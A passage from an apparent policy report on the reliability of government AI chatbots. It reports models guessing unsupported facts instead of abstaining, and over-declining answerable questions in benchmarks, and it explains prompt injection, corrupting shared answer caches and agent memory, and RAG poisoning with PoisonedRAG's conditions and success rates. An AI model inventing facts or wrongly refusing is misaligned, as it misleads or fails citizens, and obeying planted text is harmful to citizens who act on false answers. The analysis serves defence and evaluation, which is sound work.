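Newer models generally resist injected instructions better, though capability alone doesn't explain why. In Guo and Wei's tests, older open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 followed instructions in retrieved text for about a quarter of the questions, even though the prompt included an instruction not to. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but the easiest to attack. In Anthropic's comparison, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. An agency that chooses a model for its accuracy could end up with one that is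 easy to hijack.

The low figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from attacks written for other models, and Anthropic acknowledges that attacks tailored to a particular model tend to work better. In the much harsher coding test, a safety filter sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded only on those requests, and never on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An attack success rate therefore measures the whole system, including any model that takes over part of the work. For America.gov, a good result for Gemini would be little evidence of how well Grok resists attacks.

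These rates also go out of date quickly. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published about its own model.

None of these tests had a leading current model answer ordinary citizens' questions from a collection of official documents. Guo and Wei came closest in design but used old models, while Anthropic tested a recent model on different tasks. The crude injections now on the web would probably fail most of the time against a leading model. A skilled attacker who can keep revising the planted text and checking the answers is much more likely to succeed.

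### When the user is the attacker

In direct injection, the instructions come from the user. The chatbot cannot ignore all user instructions, because many are legitimate. A parent may ask for a shorter answer, for example, or one in Welsh. The chatbot has to distinguish these requests from attempts to override the operator's rules, and it sometimes fails.

The result of an attack normally appears only in the attacker's own conversation. The Government Digital Service made this point before its first public pilot in 2024. Its testers had got inappropriate output from GOV.UK Chat. The agency accepted that no model is immune, but considered a typical user highly unlikely to see such output. That view is reasonable for a service that only answers questions and keeps each conversation separate.

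A shared cache, such as America.gov's, can break this separation. Suppose such a cache stored each answer under the latest question, without the earlier messages in the conversation. An attacker could mislead the model in one message and then ask a common question, and the next person to ask it would receive the corrupted answer. Storing only answers to the first question in each conversation would prevent this.

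Memory creates a similar risk that lasts longer, because some AI systems save notes from one session to use in later ones. Xu and colleagues describe several attacks that influence an agent's later decisions by planting records in its memory. The attacker mostly harms their own account if each user has a separate memory, but a planted record can reach strangers if the system shares what it learns from everyone's conversations.

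Someone can push an official chatbot into a false statement about, say, voting dates, crop out the messages that led to it, and post a screenshot. This requires no technical flaw. People who see the screenshot can't tell that the answer was forced, and the official branding makes the false statement more believable.

The best public evidence on direct attacks against a government chatbot comes from GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service counted 508 jailbreak attempts across two public pilots, in which people asked about 26,500 questions, and reports that its guardrails prevented all 508. Baroness Lloyd (2026), answering for the government in the House of Lords under the heading *Artificial Intelligence*, said that every attempt in the October 2025 pilot had been stopped. She added that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and Anthropic had worked with the team on guardrails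 and on red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The count excludes any attempt that nobody recognised. If a guardrail classifies an attack as an ordinary question, the attack may succeed without being counted, so a perfect record against detected attempts is weak evidence about undetected ones. Staff could have found some of these when they reviewed answers, but they could easily have missed a successful attack in the first pilot, where people asked 23,838 questions and staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. In the second pilot, they reviewed the answers to 1,338 of the 2,670 questions.

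Even with a complete count, if 508 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level (roughly 3 divided by 508). That figure would apply only to attackers like those in the pilots, and the published total does not separate experts from bored users trying a trick they had seen online. The total may also include innocent questions that a guardrail flagged by mistake.

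Users typed all 508 attempts, which therefore provide no evidence about instructions in documents. An instruction in a retrieved page would enter the context after GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak check, so only the later check on the draft answer could catch its effect.

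## How planted or altered facts reach an answer

A false statement on a page that the system retrieves can be enough to poison its answer. Software that looks for hidden commands will not catch the statement, since a false sentence looks much like a true one.

### Two conditions for a planted text

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) worked out what a planted text must do for an attack to succeed. Their attacker picks a target question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the source collection. The attacker cannot read the rest of the collection or send questions to the model.

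Let D be the genuine texts and Γ the planted ones. For a question Q, the search returns the k closest texts from the combined collection, written E(Q; D ∪ Γ). LLM(Q; T) is the answer the model gives when its context contains the texts T. A planted text P, which aims at the false answer R, should meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval condition:** P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ). The search returns P for the target question.
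- **Generation condition:** LLM(Q; {P}) = R. When P is the only retrieved text, the model gives the false answer.

The generation condition is a simplification, because the context usually contains other texts and a correct one may prevail. The attack success rate takes those other texts into account. For M target questions, it is

(1/M) × Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

where the term after Σ is 1 if the system gives the false answer to question i, and 0 if it does not.

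The search can return a planted text without the text changing the model's answer. When Zou and colleagues planted texts that only repeated the question, the search returned them every time, but the model gave the false answer to only 3% of questions because the texts contained no claim to repeat. They also planted false statements without trying to improve their ranking. On one set of questions, the search returned about half of these statements and 69% of the attacks succeeded. On another set, it returned nearly all of them and every attack succeeded. A clearly written false statement on the right subject can therefore be retrieved and change the answer, even if its writer has no technical skill.

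An insider who alters an official page does not need to do anything else to get it retrieved, because the search already ranks the page highly for questions on its subject.

### What PoisonedRAG found

Zou and colleagues used three standard question sets, each paired with 2.7 million to 8.8 million genuine passages. They chose 100 target questions from each set and planted five texts per question, in a system that retrieved five passages for each answer. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded for 88% to 99% of the questions, even though the attacker knew nothing about the search software. It worked about as well against a chatbot that drew on 21 million Wikipedia passages, so the size of a collection offers little protection.

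Citizens rarely phrase a question exactly as an attacker expects. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question five ways, and the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on the first collection, from 99% to 93% on the second and from 91% to 79% on the third. The planted texts also appeared in the results for questions the attacker had not targeted. For example, a text about the number of Death Stars in *Star Wars* came up for a question about a *Star Wars* television series.

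The design favoured the attacker in some ways. The questions had short factual answers, and the experiment began with the planted texts already in the collection. Getting them there would be the hardest step in attacking a service like GOV.UK Chat. The scoring also slightly overstated the attack's success, because it counted any answer that contained the false phrase. In one case, GPT-4 repeated the false answer but said it was true only in "an alternate universe", then gave the correct one. When people checked the answers, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on the first collection fell from 97% to 92%.

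### Five places in the context

Suppose a district council offers a flood repair grant with an application deadline of 31 March. Somebody plants three texts that give the deadline as 30 June. The council's chatbot retrieves five chunks for each question, and the planted texts have similarity scores of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.81.

If the grant is well known, the collection may have six genuine chunks with the right date, scoring 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80. The top five then contain the first four of these and only one planted text, which scores 0.85.

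If hardly anyone has written about the grant, the council's page may be the only genuine chunk with the date. It scores 0.90, and the next best genuine chunk, about a different grant, scores 0.70. The same three planted texts now all get in, along with one correct chunk and one irrelevant one. If the council's page were missing and the attacker had planted two more texts, planted text could fill all five places.

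Zou and colleagues measured how the answers of a system running PaLM 2 changed as planted text filled more of the five places:

| Places filled by planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| Three | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| Five | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The columns are the three question collections, and the percentages are attack success rates. A rate of about half for a single planted text seems surprisingly high, but the other four passages in the context seldom all gave the correct answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that for most of their questions from the first collection, retrieval returned only one passage with the correct answer. The planted text therefore often competed with a single correct passage, as it would for an obscure grant. For the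 well-known grant, with four correct chunks in the context, the rate would probably be much lower.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding more correct passages to the collections. On Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. The rate fell to 11% with a moderate number of extra correct passages and to 3% with a large number. Retrieving more passages per question did not help on the original collection, because most of the extra ones were irrelevant.

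Some attacks held up better. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that needs only one planted text per question. When Zhang and colleagues tested a version of it, it succeeded 88% of the time on the original collection, 50% with a moderate number of extra correct passages and 20% with a large number.

### Whether newer systems resist

Google has withdrawn PaLM 2, and most of the other models in the PoisonedRAG experiments are also obsolete. Later studies used newer models, though often not the newest:

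| Test | Model | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Eight models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4 | Five planted texts per question | 88% to 99% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | PoisonedRAG attack, original Natural Questions | 62% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | PoisonedRAG attack, basic search | 72.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | The same attack, with a second ranking step | 34.8% |
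| Jiao and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | Five planted texts, ten passages retrieved | 77% to 87% |
| Jiao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Five planted texts, ten passages retrieved | 23% to 40% |
| *DenialRAG* | GPT-4o | One planted text | 52.3% |
| *DenialRAG* | GPT-5.2 | One planted text | 69.3% |
| *DenialRAG* | GPT-5.5 | One planted text | 39.7% |

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, point out that many working systems use a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the results. Earlier tests left this step out and so overstated the danger to such systems. The reranker in their experiment was trained only on ordinary text, yet it halved the success of the PoisonedRAG attack. They then devised a stronger attack that works despite the reranker, even with a single planted text.

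The choice of model also matters. In tests by Jiao, Wei and colleagues (*GuardRAG*, 2026), GPT-4o gave the false answer less than half as often as the older Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models from late 2024 and early 2025 and found all of them vulnerable, but Claude much less so than the rest. According to *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), the small model gpt-5-mini mostly declined to answer when it received poisoned passages, while several open models often repeated the planted claim. Declining is safer than repeating a falsehood, but it leaves the citizen without an answer.

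Newer versions of a model are not always more resistant. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared five attacks on four cheaper models and four leading ones, and all five worked less well on the leading models. But its own attack worked better against GPT-5.2 than against the older GPT-4o, then worse against GPT-5.5. One explanation in the paper is that strong models can reject claims that contradict their training, but have more trouble with claims that the facts have recently changed. Public information often does change. Benefit rates, for example, go up every April, so a model trained on last year's rate has no good reason to reject a new figure.

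Genuine but outdated documents can have the same effect. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated medical documents overrode GPT-5.5's correct answer in 74 of 83 cases, while outdated policy documents did so in only 2 of 15. The policy result is encouraging for public services, but the sample is too small to rely on.

A model does better when it can see evidence against the planted claim. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested AI agents on computer security puzzles, with false advice in their reference material. In one puzzle, the agent retrieved the false advice but rejected it after finding program code that contradicted it. This fits Zhang and colleagues' result with extra correct passages. But a chatbot that answers benefit questions can usually check a claim only against other pages.

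The benchmarks also compare defences, with mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a filter that looked for unnatural wording barely changed the attack success rate, while the best defence cut it from 62% to 5%. But such figures may overstate how well the defences work. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 published evaluations and found that at least 8 used planted texts with a telltale feature left by the way researchers generated them. A filter can score well by spotting that feature, which a real attacker's text might not have.

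The newest model in any of these tests, GPT-5.5, is no longer the latest. A current model with a reranker and several correct passages would probably repeat a planted claim far less often than the 90% PoisonedRAG reported. The results are much less reassuring for questions that only one genuine page answers.

### Impostor sites and false phone numbers

If an assistant can retrieve any public web page, one way to plant a false fact is to imitate an official source. A fraudster can copy the look of a benefits office's website, register a similar web address and publish a false helpline number.

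A page like this could easily meet both conditions. It is about what the citizen asked, so it should match the question well. A phone number is arbitrary, so nothing in a false one looks wrong, whereas a model might reject a page that says a small benefit pays £5,000 a week. The citizen may also dial the number without opening the link, and then give bank details to a stranger. The company that runs the assistant would not see the harm, because it happens on the phone.

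An impostor can more easily get a false phone number into answers about a small council office than into answers about a large department. The department's real number appears on thousands of pages, while the council office's may appear on only one page of its own website. An assistant could reduce the risk by taking contact details only from official websites. GOV.UK Chat has this protection because it draws on a closed collection, which a copycat site cannot enter.

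The poisoning benchmarks used general-knowledge questions, and the published audits of chatbots mostly used news stories. Neither gives a rate for false helpline numbers.

### Propaganda written for machines

Researchers have better evidence on propaganda, because some networks publish so many articles. The Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, believes the network aims to influence chatbots more than human readers. An assistant may retrieve the articles when it searches the web, or an AI company may collect them to train a future model.

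NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims in early 2025. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, and seven of them cited the network's articles as sources, according to The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025). An earlier NewsGuard audit, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarised, used false stories from 167 websites that posed as local American newspapers. Chatbots repeated these stories in about a third of their responses.

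Web search has made chatbots more willing to answer, but also more likely to repeat falsehoods. In August 2024, chatbots in NewsGuard's regular audit declined 31% of questions about false news stories and repeated the falsehood in 18% of cases. A year later they declined none and repeated the falsehood in 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Euronews (2025) reported that the French company Mistral's chatbot did not get worse, repeating falsehoods in 37% of cases in both years.

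### The NPR and NewsGuard test

None of those audits compared chatbots with ordinary search, which many people would use instead. NPR, the American public radio network, made that comparison with NewsGuard in July 2026 and published it in August. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the method in detail.

NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question that asked whether the event had happened and another that assumed it had and asked why. NewsGuard put the 30 questions, in English, to the six most used chatbots in the United States: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. All six could search the web. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. It also collected the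 AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo show above their results.

An answer counted as a debunk only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that met none of these tests as complete failures and those that met only some as muddled. To compare AI tools with search engines, it looked only at the worst outcomes, which were AI answers that did not challenge the falsehood in any way and first pages of search results on which the only relevant links repeated it uncritically.

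On average, the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the false stories, and they were less likely to fail completely than the search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots and Google's AI summary pointed out the mistake.

The AI summaries did worse than the ordinary search links. Overall, they debunked most of the stories, but they failed completely more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than 15, so Bing's poor result is based on few answers.

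Some answers contained both the falsehood and a warning. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The real source was a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end, where many readers would miss it. NPR did not count such answers as debunks.

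Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce a summary, which fixes those cases but means they can't be used to check whether Bing has improved more generally.

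Thirty questions are too few to rank the products precisely, but the test is good evidence that a chatbot with web search can handle prominent foreign falsehoods at least as well as a page of links. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer.

### How far planted content reaches

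Other results from the same summer are broadly similar. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 24% of the time, compared with 53% for seven Chinese chatbots. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which counted as a failure, so they repeated the claims less than 53% of the time.

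These percentages do not show how often people meet planted falsehoods, because the testers chose to ask about stories they knew to be false. Half of NPR's questions were worded as if the falsehood were true. An ordinary question, such as how to renew a passport, is very different. The audits also used different questions and scoring rules, so the drop from 35% in August 2025 to about a quarter in 2026 may not be a real improvement. But the audits give no sign that millions of propaganda articles have made chatbots steadily worse.

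It is also hard to show that a planted page caused a wrong answer, because the chatbot may have just accepted the question's false premise. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. This suggests that the sources had some influence, although stories with few good sources would produce the same pattern. The AI tools cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so these networks do not seem to have gained special access to AI answers.

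The result can depend greatly on the system, as it did for a question about a petition to remove Taiwan's president. In NPR's test, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In an audit by NewsGuard, Copilot answered the same question by citing an article from a network of 13 fake news sites, and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

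Field and laboratory evidence agree that planted content works best when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often under these conditions. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. A study in *Nature*, cited by NPR, found that models described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, probably because the state controls much of what appears in Chinese.

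NewsGuard's researchers had written a fact check for every story in NPR's test, and several of the stories were international news. A false deadline for a council grant would attract no fact-checkers and perhaps no news coverage. NPR's results are therefore a poor guide to questions about local services, small schemes and rules a government has just announced.

A closed official collection keeps out most planted text, but it can be vulnerable to false information that gets in. Government websites try to state each rule in one place so that people do not find conflicting versions. The chatbot may therefore have only one page with the right answer, and no other page to contradict a planted or altered figure.

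## How a model misstates a correct source

A chatbot can give a wrong answer even when the official page is correct and nobody has tampered with its sources. Either the search retrieves the wrong text, or the model misuses the text it was given. An agency needs to know which has happened, because improving the search will not fix the second problem.

### When the search supplies the wrong text

The search may miss the right page. Suppose someone who lives alone asks whether taking in a lodger will change "my bill". The answer is on the page about the council tax discount for people who live alone, but the search returns several pages about energy bills, which are accurate but don't answer the question.

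An outdated page can also rank above the current one. If passport fees have gone up, a two-year-old news release about the previous increase may match a question about fees better than the current price table. The news release was correct when it came out, and nobody has a duty to update it. The Government Digital Service reduces this risk by giving extra weight to current material, but this works only where a page's metadata is accurate.

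Splitting pages into chunks can also separate a rule from its conditions. British drivers have to renew their licences every three years from the age of 70. If the age appears only in the heading and the software stores the paragraph without it, the chunk seems to apply to every driver. GOV.UK Chat's chunks keep their headings, but that does not help when an exception has its own section further down the page. For example, a chunk about applying online looks complete even if the next section excludes anyone who has recently changed their name.

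### When the model misuses the right text

The model may merge rules for different places or groups. For example, prescriptions are free in Wales, while many adults in England have to pay. If a patient in Cardiff asks about charges and the search returns a passage about each country, the model might wrongly apply England's rules and answer that prescriptions in Wales are free only for people with an exemption certificate.

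The model may also fill a gap in the source from its training. Suppose a council's page explains how to have an old sofa collected but leaves out the fee. The model has processed many other councils' prices, so it may add a plausible £25. The rest of the answer matches the page, which makes the invented fee hard to notice.

Finally, the model may give a general rule without the condition that decides the case. Suppose foreign students can work 20 hours a week in term time if they are taking a degree, but only 10 if they are on a lower-level course. A student at a further education college asks about working hours and gets the answer "up to 20 hours a week". This is probably the hardest of these errors to catch, because the quoted words do appear in the source. The student didn't mention the type of course, so a good answer would give both limits or ask which type of course it is.

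### Why models guess

When a page does not give a fee, the model could report that the fee is missing, but it often guesses instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this guessing to both how models learn and how developers test them.

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces some false statements even if everything in the collection is true. Imagine a test that contains equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones. A model can take this test by accepting the statements to which it assigns a high probability. Leaving out some usually small correction terms, the result is:

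rate of false statements written ≳ 2 × rate of mistakes on the test

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays don't, so a model that has not learned a particular date cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A small council's collection fee is a similar kind of fact.

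Developers then train the model further to reduce such errors, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, which is never less than the zero points for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They point out that the same problem applies to retrieval systems, because such tests still reward guessing when the search fails to settle the question.

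They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds t, so the model should answer only then. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2.) A model that is 80% confident would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it should answer. At 70% confidence it would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

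### How well the explanation holds up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, published in *Nature*. They used 4,326 short factual questions without source documents. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

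| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from two published scores, plain accuracy and a score that subtracts a point for each error. The safeguard removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors but lowered its accuracy by 10 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. This shows that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, though not that scoring caused these models to guess.

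The models abstained more when the question stated a higher penalty, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

Smaller models may ignore the stated penalty altogether. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a confidence threshold written into the question. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. An agency that tells its chatbot to answer only when it is 90% sure therefore cannot assume that 90% of the answers will be correct.

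Changing the incentives during training looks more promising. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models received a reward for answering "I don't know". A moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. However, some of the experiments used mathematics problems, which are very different from benefit rules.

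According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), better scoring cannot eliminate hallucination because fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some errors, which scoring only amplifies. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucination entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and abstaining on everything else. They are right, but a public chatbot built this way would be little more useful than a list of frequently asked questions.

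The incentive argument explains the invented collection fee, where the model had no evidence and guessed anyway, better than it explains the answer given to the Cardiff patient. A model that has mixed up two countries' rules may be highly confident in the result, and a penalty for errors only discourages answers in which the model has low confidence.

### Whether the retrieved text is enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate search failures from reading failures. It calls the context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. For example, a text that places Ali in Paris does not show which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Without having the correct answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched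 human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

The leading models of 2024 usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient, but when it was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Retrieval also made them less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while for Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 19%. Much of that drop is welcome, because retrieval is supposed to let a model answer more questions. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any related text raises a model's confidence, even if it doesn't contain the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly reports that models became overconfident when they received only unhelpful passages, so a model might answer more cautiously if the search returns nothing.

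Models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others used facts from the model's training. This is useful in a general assistant, but a government chatbot should arguably abstain, because the citizen cannot check the answer against the linked page.

More recent tests show that models still struggle to judge when to abstain. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could already answer and introduced a flaw into the question or the text, such as removing a necessary fact, making two statements contradict each other, or asking for more detail than the text contained. The model had to recognise when the flaw ruled out an answer and name the type of flaw. With a single document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 73.0%. With several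 documents, which is closer to how a public chatbot works, it scored 36.1% and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. These scores are a little harsh, since a model that correctly abstained but named the wrong flaw got no credit. Larger models did no better, nor did models given more time to reason.

Models can also fail by declining questions they should answer. In the single-document test, GPT-4o rarely answered a question it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models wrongly declined to answer in Japanese and English. The rate was 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the only model singled out for noticing every contradiction between sources, while many others relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. GOV.UK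 Chat's pilot used Claude Sonnet 4, so its answers may have been too cautious. All these models now have successors, and the exact rates will have changed.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the source when they summarise a text they have been given, although this should be easier because they have the whole source and do not need to search. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has since made its own summarising test harder so that it challenges models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

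### A worked error rate

Some invented but plausible figures show how search and reading errors combine. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 95% of questions, and the model answers 6% of those wrongly. When the search misses the passage, the model declines to answer half the questions and gets the rest wrong.

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Passage found, correct answer | 0.95 × 0.94 | 89.3% |
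| Passage found, wrong answer | 0.95 × 0.06 | 5.7% |
| Passage missed, wrong answer | 0.05 × 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Passage missed, question declined | 0.05 × 0.5 | 2.5% |

The chatbot gives a wrong answer to 5.7% + 2.5% = 8.2% of all questions. It answers 97.5% of them, so 8.2/97.5 = 8.4% of its answers are wrong. The gap between the two rates is small here, but it grows as a chatbot declines more questions, so publishers should state whether an error rate is a share of all questions or only of those answered.

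This agency should probably reduce the model's reading errors before improving its search, even though missed passages affect only 5% of questions and cause about 30% of the errors. Halving the reading errors would lower the overall error rate from 8.2% to 5.4%, while finding the right passage 99% of the time would lower it to 6.4%.

The agency could also tell the model to abstain whenever the passage does not support an answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test of older models in which an instruction like this stopped GPT-4o from giving unsupported answers, but also made it decline 10% of the questions it could have answered. If the same happened here, and the extra refusals fell evenly on right and wrong answers, wrong answers would drop from 8.2% to 5.1% of all questions and correct answers from 89.3% to 80.4%, while the chatbot would decline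 14.5% of questions instead of 2.5%.

The instruction prevents about three wrong answers for every nine correct ones it loses, so it is an improvement if a wrong answer does at least roughly three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This ratio happens to be almost the same as the 3-point penalty for t = 0.75. A wrong library opening time probably does less harm than that, but a wrong deadline for a benefit appeal could do much more. An agency might therefore reasonably set different levels of caution for different subjects.

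### Faithful to a wrong page

All these calculations assume that the official page is correct. Groundedness doesn't require this assumption, because it depends only on the retrieved text. Joren and colleagues likewise count a context as sufficient even if the answer it contains is false, because a working system has no list of true answers to check against.

In the earlier example, a benefit page still listed £80 after the rate had risen to £84. A chatbot that answered £80 would be fully grounded but wrong. If the model had learned the new rate from news stories in its training data and answered £84, it would be correct but ungrounded. A groundedness check would pass the wrong answer and reject the right one. A high groundedness score is therefore not evidence that the answers are true, but the check is still worth having because official pages are usually more reliable than a model's memory.

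The Government Digital Service scores GOV.UK Chat separately for groundedness and factual accuracy. It judges groundedness against the content the search retrieved, and accuracy against GOV.UK sources. An answer that repeats an outdated figure from a news release could therefore pass the groundedness test and fail the accuracy test, because the current figure is elsewhere on the site. But if the only page on the subject is wrong, an answer that repeats it passes both tests. To find that error, somebody would have to compare the page with a source outside the website, such as the regulations that set the benefit rate.

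## How often answers about public services are wrong

Published failure rates for AI answers about public services and elections range from 0% to about 90%. Testers asked different questions and defined failure differently, which explains much of the variation. Most of the evidence is about government services in Britain and voting in the United States.

### What general models remember of GOV.UK

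Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (*The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, 2026) built CitizenQuery-UK, the Open Data Institute's collection of citizen queries, from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5, write questions and answers from each page on behalf of imaginary citizens of different ages, incomes and regions. To make the questions sound human, they modelled the style on real posts from online forums, mainly Reddit. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs.

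The published results cover 7,355 of these questions, but the four ChatGPT models answered only 500. The 11 models had no web search, so the test measures how much of GOV.UK they had learned in training. An assistant that can look up the relevant page should do better.

The scores are easy to misread as the share of answers that were correct. A program splits each answer into separate claims, and another model checks whether the reference answer supports each one. The score then combines two fractions:

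precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims / facts in the reference answer (at most 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer on a benefit contains 10 facts, and a model makes 12 claims, of which 9 are supported. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and the score is 0.82. The score would be the same whether the three unsupported claims were harmless extra details or included a false deadline.

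Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, but some answers scored far lower. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of only 0.81. If each of its answers had scored either 0.96 or zero, about 15% would have been zeros, and the published spread of scores roughly fits that pattern. The same calculation gives about 5% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A very low score does not prove an answer wrong, since the model may have answered a different part of the question or the judge may have erred. But a citizen would probably prefer the model with fewer such answers, even though its typical answer scored slightly lower.

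The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is a weak point because it is a small model and was also one of the 11 under test. Claude 4.5 Haiku came first even though it made nearly 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained, and any claim the reference does not support should lower the score. A reference answer averages about 500 characters, or perhaps 80 words, which can hardly support so many claims, so the judge's scores were probably too high. However, Majithia and colleagues compared 100 outputs with human judgements and found only minor differences.

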